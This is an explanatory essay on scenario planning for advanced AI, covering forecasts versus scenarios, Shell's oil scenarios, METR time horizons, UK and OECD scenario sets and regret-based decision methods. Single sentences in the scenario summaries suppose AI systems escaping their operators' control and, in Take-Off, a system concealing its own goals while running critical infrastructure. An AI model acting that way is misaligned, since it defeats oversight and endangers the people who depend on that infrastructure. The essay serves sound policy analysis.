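# Scenario planning for advanced AI, and the effect of shared terms on policy discussion

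## Scenarios, forecasts and the terms for advanced AI

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Armed forces, companies and governments have practised it since the mid-twentieth century, on subjects such as war and energy supply, and in the 2020s they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government has written five scenarios for AI in 2030, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used foresight to study the risks and benefits of AI, and research groups have published accounts of the coming years, some with dates and probabilities. Ministers and company boards have to make decisions about advanced AI even though nobody can forecast it with much confidence.

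### One question in three forms

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that someone can check later. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. An invented example illustrates the difference. A tax authority employs 400 programmers and has to decide how many to recruit over the next five years, while AI systems get better at programming.

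A forecast for the authority might read: "There is a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system on the market will complete half of a fixed set of programming projects that each take a skilled person a month." Somebody can run the test in January 2029. One result proves little about the forecaster, but a hundred such forecasts show whether events she rated at 60 percent happen about 60 percent of the time.

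A scenario might read: "In 2030 AI systems write and maintain nearly all of the authority's code, and 250 of the programmers have left. The foreign supplier triples its price. The people who could have taken the work back have other jobs." This scenario is worth writing if the recruitment plan would fail in those circumstances, even though nobody claims that they will occur.

Strategic foresight is the wider exercise. The authority writes that scenario and two more, say one in which AI progress stalls in 2027 and one in which the courts forbid AI systems to handle tax records unsupervised. It then checks how the recruitment plan would perform in each, which planners call a stress test. It may find that keeping sixty people who understand the old code costs little and helps in all three. Finally, it sets a trigger, an observable event that will reopen the plan. *Artificial General Intelligence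 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, proposes such a trigger. It says planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios once AI systems complete programming projects of several weeks on their own.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and four kinds of future

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces a risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it can estimate the rate from past records and improve the estimate with more records. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) bases its case for scenarios on this distinction, and says that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by more data or calculation.

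Some aspects of AI development can probably be forecast, though its overall course remains deeply uncertain. Sarma and colleagues find predictive signal in some of the inputs to AI, such as trends in computing power and investment. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger, even when they use the same definitions.

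Foresight practitioners sort futures into four kinds and often draw them as a cone that widens from the present. A possible future is anything that could happen, however strange, such as AI systems running the entire tax authority by next spring. A plausible future could happen given our current understanding of the world, such as a supplier tripling its price. A probable future is one that present trends make likely, such as programmers using AI every day. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, and choosing it depends on values as much as on evidence. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University in which participants imagined AI futures of each kind and wrote basic policies for them.

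Confusion between "plausible" and "probable" causes the most trouble. In its review of scenario planning, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) explains that a scenario is plausible if it could happen, and that planners treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. Each scenario must also be internally consistent, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects, and the scenarios must differ in structure instead of varying one base case. An official who rejects a scenario as unlikely is judging it as a forecast. She may have a good reason, because her staff have limited time and she can't decide how to divide it if all the scenarios are treated as equally plausible.

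### From nuclear war to oil

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, used invented sequences of events to think about nuclear war, which had no run of past cases to study. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario, as Abdelwahed and colleagues paraphrase it, as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. Kahn's approach interested planners at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who led those planners, and his colleague Edward Newland went on to shape scenario planning across the group, according to Harvard Business Review (2013).

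In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how Shell planned from 1965 with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which used forecasts to look six years ahead. Wack thought that forecasts are usually right, because tomorrow usually resembles today, and that this makes them dangerous. Managers come to rely on them, and they fail when major changes come. He notes that in the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

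Wack's first attempt at scenario planning failed. In 1970 the French planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and French oil regulation (liberalised or unchanged), into four scenarios. These led to obvious and conflicting strategies, which gave managers no basis for a decision. But the work taught the planners to separate uncertain outcomes from those that past events had already determined. Wack's example is a monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later.

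When applied to oil, the method began with each producing country's interests. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping at the rate the West expected. Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the oil. No major exporter had both the reserves and a reason to meet the demand that oil companies were projecting. A shock was therefore coming, though its date and size were uncertain.

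Shell's top managers saw this argument in September 1972, in six scenarios grouped into two families. One family described a disruption of supply. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, and was included to show what a manager had to believe to expect business as usual. One scenario in this second family required three extremely unlikely conditions together: huge discoveries in every oil province, producers content to drain their reserves for cash, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. The scenarios impressed the managers, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them.

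That disappointment changed Wack's aim. He concluded that each manager makes decisions using a mental model of the world, which he called a microcosm, and that "unless the corporate microcosm changes, managerial behavior will not change". The planners therefore designed the 1973 scenarios to address the concerns of particular managers. They told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. For the doubters, they added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

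The oil embargo began in October 1973. Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario unit, published his account of the work twelve years later. He wrote that the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, and that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts. His article is therefore more useful for understanding the purpose of scenarios than for judging how well they work.

### Four terms for advanced AI

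People who plan for AI use several overlapping terms for what they expect, whereas oil planners shared a definition of a barrel.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed threshold for it. OpenAI describes AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most".

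The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. The stricter definition is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some surveys use a weaker definition, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues give a version of each definition in the same report. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and researchers checked it.

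Transformative AI is defined by how much it could change society rather than by its abilities. The philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others use different thresholds, and one later scheme has three levels.

The time horizon is a measurement, and so more exact. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps, then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve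 to the results, which gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(b·log t − a))

A more capable system has a larger *a* for the same *b*, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so its logarithm is *a*/*b*.

Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and results on individual tasks vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering,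 machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares agents' performance with what a new hire could do, rather than someone who already knows the project.

According to the Government Office for Science, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added a stronger model and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 12-hour figure is below that limit and therefore sound to quote, though it was old by the end of the year. METR's next update, in November, included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

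The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into anything from about 5 to about 28 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI systems, task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes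 to 5 hours.

The commentator Naam makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that time horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. This is one critic's reading of company data, but it fits METR's finding that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

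### AI in late 2026

By November 2026 AI systems could do long, well-specified technical tasks with little supervision, and they were speeding up the development of their successors. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. Human researchers still directed the work, and the models' judgment lagged behind their technical ability. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found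 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two disputes

People who plan for advanced AI disagree about how to explore possible futures. Some want several scenarios without probabilities, while others want probabilities included. Others would describe one future in detail or have people play governments and companies in a game. Planners also disagree about terms. Some define the change they are planning for by its effect on society, some define it by what the systems can do, and some avoid a general term. Unnoticed differences in definition can confuse the debate about methods.

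Suppose an official in a labour ministry asks an AI researcher when AGI will arrive, and she says 2030. She means the year such a system will first exist, probably inside the company that built it. He thinks she means the year of mass redundancies and starts to plan a retraining budget that peaks then. An economist later tells him to expect no major effect on jobs until 2045. The official decides that the experts are too divided to give a useful date, and instead proposes scenarios ranging from "AGI by 2030" to "AGI after 2045". The researcher objects that she can give a probability for 2030 and that he is discarding that information.

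They are now arguing about scenarios and probabilities over two dates that never conflicted. Sarma and colleagues use the same pair of dates and point out that both may be correct, because the researcher predicts when a capability will exist and the economist predicts when it will have an economic effect. Between those dates, firms have to put the systems to use. In US factories, productivity gains from electricity trailed its adoption by two to four decades. AI may spread much faster, as ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The length of the gap between capability and economic effect is the uncertainty that matters most for a retraining budget, and the official's scenarios leave it out.

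## The case for several scenarios without probabilities

The AI researcher in that example could put a probability on 2030, and she thought the official was discarding it. Planners who deliberately omit probabilities think such a number is much less informative than it seems, and that a ministry can choose a good policy without it.

The best evidence for leaving out probabilities comes from interviews with experts. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in computer science, robotics and AI security to help them write a set of scenarios for the OECD. The experts' predictions of what AI would be able to do in 2030 fit either slower progress or progress at the present pace, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some could imagine AI that surpasses people at almost everything by 2030. Others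 doubted that AI would match people even over decades, and some thought progress might stop altogether. The experts had little confidence in their own predictions, and the team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The experts disagree about causes, such as whether present methods can ever produce systems that keep learning after release. Averaging their nine answers into a percentage would hide that disagreement from the minister who has to act.

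It is also hard to define the event that a scenario's probability would describe. Percentages only add up to 100 when the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility. The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios as overlapping, because the real future will contain elements of each and could pass from one into another. Hobbs and colleagues accept that their own list leaves out some plausible futures, and that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, which fits none of their classes neatly. Each scenario also combines many details. The UK office's Slow Burn scenario includes a market correction in 2028, populist parties campaigning against AI, and young people who depend on AI companions for friendship. The chance that all of this happens is close to zero, but knowing that doesn't help an official judge whether her policy would cope with most of it.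 A forecaster can avoid the problem by rewriting the scenarios as separate, checkable outcomes, though she then has forecasts rather than scenarios.

In practice, labelling a scenario 5 percent likely gives a busy minister a reason not to read it. But scenarios are meant to make people think through futures they would otherwise dismiss. The Government Office for Science concedes that getting value from them "to some extent requires suspending disbelief".

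Scenarios without probabilities can also help governments coordinate. If the health department and the treasury each plan around their own forecast of AI, their plans may not fit together, and neither will accept the other's forecast. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use the Government Office for Science scenarios as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Twelve departments and the AI Security Institute, the government's own AI testing body, took part in the workshops. That many organisations can agree more easily that five futures are worth testing than on how likely each one is.

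The office puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work, but it also states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few large companies will probably go on dominating the market for the most advanced systems. These positions are compatible because the predictions concern features that recur in most or all of the scenarios, which are like the rain that has already fallen in Wack's example of the Ganges. The office declines to give odds only on what varies between the scenarios.

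### How the UK office built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They began by looking for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain. They settled on five: the capability of AI, who owns and has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

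Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, far too many to write up or discuss in a meeting. Using morphological analysis, the office compared each outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full narrative for each.

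The elimination step is easy to try by hand. In an annex to the 2026 edition, the office describes how the factors affect one another. It expects safety measures to lag behind when capability improves quickly. It also expects high capability to encourage an arms race, which damages cooperation between countries. And it argues that no country can guarantee security alone, because that takes internationally agreed standards. Suppose an analyst treats these three expectations as strict rules and applies them to three of the factors, each either high or low:

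| Capability | Security | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Out: safety lags, and an arms race prevents cooperation |
| High | High | Low | Out: safety lags, and there are no shared standards |
| High | Low | High | Out: an arms race prevents cooperation |
| High | Low | Low | Kept |
| Low | High | High | Kept |
| Low | High | Low | Out: there are no shared standards |
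| Low | Low | High | Kept |
| Low | Low | Low | Kept |

Four of the eight combinations survive. With two more factors that no rule touches, the same rules would cut 32 combinations to 16.

This exercise also shows the method's weak point, which is that somebody has to decide how unlikely a combination must be before it counts as impossible. That is a judgement of probability, made early and without being stated, although the people making it have said that they make no such judgements. "An arms race prevents cooperation" is a claim about what usually happens, and the office words it as a tendency. It is not a contradiction like "everyone uses AI and nobody has access to it". One of the office's own 2026 scenarios, Transformation Economy, combines high security with very low cooperation, which the strict rules would have excluded.

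For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept most of this framework and rewrote the evidence and the narratives. It made labour displacement a sixth factor, because the 2023 set had not separated how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. It also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5, and added Augmented Growth, a scenario with new themes, to balance risks with opportunities. The scores below are from the narratives. The published descriptions of the charts differ slightly, for example by putting security in Slow Burn at about 5.

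| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcomes that the office considers plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 still involves some change. Even in the two scenarios with the lowest capability, AI writes nearly all software code by 2030 and performs as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks.

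The set's most useful feature is that it holds capability constant while other things change. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI, which can do most of a remote worker's job and complete projects that would take an experienced human a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Many new jobs appear, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and AI agents carry out entire projects. Only half of the people they replace find other work. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and the resulting fall in consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth expected from AI. For a labour ministry, the difference between these two futures may matter more than the year the technology arrives.

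Slow Burn and Open Frontier form a similar pair at the lower level of capability. In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attacks, and firms are wary of giving AI much autonomy. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify have almost caught up with the best private ones. This makes AI cheap and reduces dependence on the United States, but criminals can remove the safeguards, and some systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages. Take-Off is not part of a pair; from 2029 its leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work, and one of them conceals goals of its own while running critical infrastructure.

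The scenarios in the table also omit the combination of high capability and low adoption. Adoption is never below 4 when capability is 3 or more. The office admits that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, and that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if organisations, laws and customs stand in the way. The difference between AI's capability and its economic effect mattered most to the official with the retraining budget, but he could work through all five scenarios without considering a future in which AI can do most office jobs and employers are slow to let it.

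The Government Office for Science lists other limits. Shortages of computing power, data or energy may hold back widespread use of AI in more futures than the scenarios suggest. The factors do not directly cover effects on society such as loneliness, inequality or the quality of work, so users who care about these must add them. Evidence about capability comes partly from METR's time horizons, which are biased towards structured tasks.

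The office deliberately left UK policy out of the scenarios, their largest omission, so that departments could insert their own policies and see what changed. As a result, no British government responds to anything in them, even when unemployment climbs to recession levels in Transformation Economy. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a policy, but it also makes the scenarios less plausible as descriptions of 2030, since a real government would react long before then, and its reaction would alter adoption and public trust. The office says that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

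### How the OECD set differs

The OECD scenarios of February 2026 have a narrower focus, which is how capable AI will be in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues describe four broad classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They treat investment, regulation and public opinion as possible causes of each pace of progress, but do not cover the consequences for jobs or security.

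Each class has a historical comparison to help readers who find the class hard to believe in. Stalled progress resembles the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Slowed progress resembles the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s. Continued progress resembles the doubling of computer power roughly every two years for five decades, and accelerating progress resembles the fall in the cost of reading DNA between 2000 and 2020.

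The team also gives each class a number by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In the stalled class, the horizon for software tasks doubles once more and stops at four hours, which the measured horizon had already passed when the paper came out. In the slowed class, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and the horizon reaches two days by mid-2030. In the continued class, the doubling time stays constant and the horizon reaches 24 days. In the accelerated class, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the horizon exceeds a month.

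These assumptions sound close together, but they lead to very different places. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

d · (r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

months. The paper reports a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. At that steady pace, 56 months contain eight doublings, which multiply the horizon by 256. When *r* is 1.3, the same 56 months contain fewer than five doublings, and the horizon grows about 25-fold. When *r* is 0.9 they contain more than fifteen, and it grows about 40,000-fold. (On the last assumption the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, so it is only a way of making "faster" concrete.) Nobody in 2025 could have told from a few years of data which value of *r* was right, and this is a good argument for looking at all of them.

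Each class has two variants, because AI might improve unevenly. The main versions assume that AI's abilities, which the team scores on nine indicators, keep improving at their present relative rates. In Forgetful AI, a variant of continued progress, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but still cannot retain what they learn on the job. In Digital-Only AI, the other variant, robots lag far behind. The stalled class has variants for narrow tools and simple agents, and the slowed class has variants for simple robots and AI with poor social skills. The variants of accelerated progress are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people at most or all tasks.

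Hobbs and colleagues present the evidence for and against each class alongside it, and the UK office could usefully do the same. They cite algorithmic progress as evidence against a stall, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They also cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent as evidence against acceleration, though METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken that objection. Readers can therefore judge the odds for themselves, even though the team gives none.

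The OECD team and the UK office disagree about the range of plausible futures. The OECD team, using information up to October 2025, thought that AI in 2030 might be no better than it was then. The UK office, publishing in June 2026, has no such scenario. Even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Eight months of progress may justify the difference, but a department that uses only the UK scenarios will never test its plans against a plateau in AI capability.

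### Testing a policy against the set

A policy team can use a set of scenarios to stress-test a draft plan. The Government Office for Science tells teams to ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder the plan, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today for the plan to keep working. Teams should also decide what to measure to tell which future is approaching, and these measurements can become triggers for action.

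Suppose the labour ministry plans to retrain redundant office workers to supervise AI systems. The plan works in Augmented Growth, where firms create many such jobs, but fails in Transformation Economy, where the new jobs depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A scheme that let people choose between supervising AI and, say, nursing would work in both. Officials could find this out without knowing which future was more likely, and they might not have thought of nursing if they had planned only for the future they expected.

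The office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. The other tests the plan against shocks, such as policies that fail, trends that stop or events that nobody expects. One of the office's examples is a regime of safety checks that fails because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every possible use.

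Departments also adapt the scenarios to their own policy areas. The Government Office for Science reports that the Department of Health and Social Care extended three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) further into the future. The department examined what each would mean for patients, staff, the care system and equality, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector to check whether the results were credible. This does not show whether the work changed any decision.

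The department's selection is open to criticism. It assumed high AI capability because it thought the important question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. That assumption may well be right, but it is a forecast. A hospital trust that reorganises its clinics around AI could be in serious trouble if the systems stop improving, and a test that uses only the three more capable futures can't reveal that risk. The same problem will tend to arise wherever a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, since a team with limited time has to drop some and will drop those it finds unlikely, without having to write down how unlikely they are or defend the figure.

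### Choosing by regret

A stress test often shows that every option fails somewhere, and then the team needs a way to choose. One method that needs no probabilities compares regrets. The regret of a policy in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the payoff of the policy. In symbols, if *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of policy *a* in future *s*, then

regret(a, s) = max over all policies b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

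The cautious choice is the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

In an invented example, a labour ministry plans for three futures, in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The ministry can wait and see, set up a retraining scheme with a fixed annual budget, or start a small scheme and expand it in stages when a trigger occurs, such as a fall of a fifth in vacancies for junior office staff. Officials score the results out of 10. The table gives each payoff, with the regret in brackets.

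| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 (0) | 3 (4) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Fixed scheme | 5 (3) | 7 (0) | 3 (2) | 3 |
| Staged scheme with triggers | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) | 2 |

Waiting is best if progress slows, because the ministry spends nothing on a problem that stays small. But if progress accelerates, waiting does 5 points worse than the best policy. The fixed scheme can fall 3 points short of the best policy, while the staged scheme never falls more than 2 points short. That makes the staged scheme the safest, even though it is the best choice in only one of the three futures.

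The table also shows when the researcher's probabilities would matter. If acceleration is impossible, waiting beats the staged scheme on average only when the chance of a slowdown is above 60 percent. If acceleration is the only alternative to a slowdown, that chance must be above 71 percent. So the official can ignore the exact number as long as he is confident that the chance of a slowdown is below 60 percent. Otherwise, the number matters and he should ask for it.

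A known flaw of choosing by regret is that an option nobody would pick can change the result. Suppose an adviser proposes a national crash programme worth 11 points if progress continues and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 8, so the ministry rejects it. But including it in the comparison raises the best payoff if progress continues from 7 to 11. The largest regret of the staged scheme rises to 5 and that of the fixed scheme only to 4, so the fixed scheme now looks safer, although neither scheme has changed. Officials who use the method should therefore check whether their answer depends on options they would never adopt.

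The result also depends on which futures the table includes. If the ministry dropped the slow future, as the health department did, the staged scheme would still be the best choice, with a largest regret of 1. If it considered only the slow future, it would wait. The payoffs also depend on somebody's judgement of how to weigh a wasted training budget against a year of unemployment.

Robust Decision Making applies the same idea to hundreds or thousands of futures. Researchers at RAND developed it, and water agencies have used it to plan for droughts they cannot predict. Analysts first agree on the policy options, the uncertain factors and the measure of success. They then build a computer model that calculates how each option performs under any combination of the factors, run it for many combinations, and work out the regrets. They search the results for the conditions that make a promising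 policy fail, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and repeat the analysis.

The invented case is simple enough to extend this way on paper. Let the pace of progress take any value from 0 (slowed) through 1 (continued) to 2 (accelerated), and let the payoffs change in a straight line between the three futures. Testing the policies at every hundredth of a point gives 201 futures. The largest regret of the staged scheme is still 2, and the regret of waiting exceeds that once the pace is above about 0.71. Waiting can therefore be a poor choice even if progress slows somewhat. The official could not have learned this from three scenarios, and he can use it to decide roughly where to set a trigger.

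With a second factor, such as how quickly employers adopt AI, twenty values of each would give 400 futures, including the combination of high capability and low adoption that the UK set leaves out. This method still uses scenarios, but only at the end, to describe the conditions in which a policy fails.

However, Robust Decision Making needs a model, which is a serious obstacle to using it for AI. Nobody has an account of how employment responds to improvements in AI that is as reliable as a water agency's knowledge of how a reservoir responds to less rain. The Government Office for Science notes that the effects of automation on productivity and growth remain a key uncertainty, and that further modelling is under way. Until that work produces something trustworthy, running a thousand futures through a doubtful model will mostly give a false impression of thoroughness, and it may be more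 honest to use five well-chosen stories.

### Letting a computer find the scenarios

In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues proposed a way to automate the selection of scenarios. They argue that a workshop has time for only a few factors and three to five narratives, that participants may favour futures that feel familiar, and that repeating the workshop whenever conditions change is impractical. Their program, Polyscene, searches for every outcome that a chain of events could reach and returns one scenario for each.

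An analyst first describes the present situation and the events that could change it, with what each event requires and what it alters. She lists the actors and what they want. She then picks the drivers, the factors whose final values distinguish one scenario from another, and limits the number of events.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the region is at war. There are five possible events: war breaks out, an oil-importing country sends supplies to its ally, the cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. With a limit of three events per scenario, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the importer supplies its ally, and the united cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.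 A future with both a war and a divided cartel takes four events, which exceeds the limit.

The program enforces the criteria for a good scenario as rules. It applies the consistency check of morphological analysis at every step of the story, so an embargo cannot remain in force after the cartel has split. Every actor must have a reason for what it does, and every event must connect with the rest. A scenario must change something the organisation cares about, in this case the importer's ability to buy oil, and it must not end in the outcome the organisation already expected. The program never ranks scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures over strange ones.

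The UK method uses morphological analysis, which produces an end state, such as high capability with low cooperation, but a writer must then invent the events that lead to it. Polyscene supplies those events, which are natural candidates for triggers. It also searches every possibility within the analyst's description, whereas experts voting on combinations may discard one only because none of them found it interesting.

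The evidence that the program finds the right futures is encouraging but limited. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight scenarios, in which a total of five different pairs were at war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, all between pairs the program had included. A random choice of five pairs would include all three about once in 45 attempts.

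An informed observer in 2021 would not have chosen at random, though, so a workshop of regional experts would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also published after the period had ended, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they put into the model. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

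Both tests concern subjects in which the actors have a few familiar moves, such as countries mobilising or making peace and shipping lines diverting vessels. To use the program for AI, an analyst would have to write down what developers, governments and the AI systems themselves can do, what each wants, and what has to happen before AI research can run without people. Hobbs and colleagues report that their experts disagreed about whether AI will learn to plan over long periods in complex settings, which AI research without people would probably require. The program would explore whichever answer the analyst gave it.

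## The case for probabilities and for one detailed scenario

Polyscene and the UK and OECD teams do not rank their scenarios, but a labour ministry with one budget and perhaps a dozen analysts has to decide which ones to focus on. Forecasters argue that it should do so with explicit probabilities, because officials' unstated estimates would shape the plan anyway and nobody could correct them. Colleagues can dispute a written number, and somebody can check it in 2030.

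### Weighing the payoffs

When the ministry compared regrets, it preferred the staged retraining scheme to the fixed scheme and to waiting. A forecaster would instead multiply each policy's payoff in each future by the probability of that future, then add up the results:

expected payoff(a) = sum over all futures s of p(s) · u(a, s)

Waiting earns 8 points if AI progress slows, 3 if it continues and 0 if it accelerates. If these outcomes have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, the expected payoff of waiting is 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 0, or 6.85. The table shows the expected payoffs of all three policies under three sets of probabilities.

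| Chance that progress slows / continues / accelerates | Wait | Fixed scheme | Staged scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 percent | 6.85 | 5.20 | 5.95 |
| 30 / 60 / 10 percent | 4.20 | 6.00 | 5.90 |
| 20 / 50 / 30 percent | 3.10 | 5.40 | 5.70 |

Each policy scores highest under one set of probabilities, so the official's best choice depends on what he believes about AI. At 30/60/10 the staged scheme trails the fixed one by only a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter when officials guessed the payoffs on a ten-point scale. At 80/15/5 it trails waiting by 0.9. The ministry therefore gives up little by relying on regret, unless it has good grounds for confidence in a slowdown or in steady progress.

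The same arithmetic can be used to infer a probability from a decision. A ministry that waits instead of starting the staged scheme is acting as if it put the chance of a slowdown above 60 percent, and a parliamentary committee could reasonably ask why. Treating all scenarios as equal also gives them weights, which depend on how the scenarios are divided. With three futures, acceleration gets a weight of one third. If a colleague splits acceleration into "AGI" and "superintelligence", as the OECD team did, and weights the four futures equally, acceleration's total weight rises to one half without any new evidence about AI.

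Forecasters can push this argument too far. We can infer at best a range of probabilities from a decision. Ministers with very different beliefs about AI, or none, could all choose the staged scheme, perhaps just to avoid the worst mistake.

Expected payoffs fix one flaw of choosing by regret, because adding an option never changes the order of the others. But they favour gambles. The national crash programme, worth 11 points if progress continues and nothing otherwise, would score highest with probabilities of 30/60/10, at 6.6 points, even though it has a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing. An official who finds that unacceptable has to give failure a payoff below zero, or consider the worst case as well as the average.

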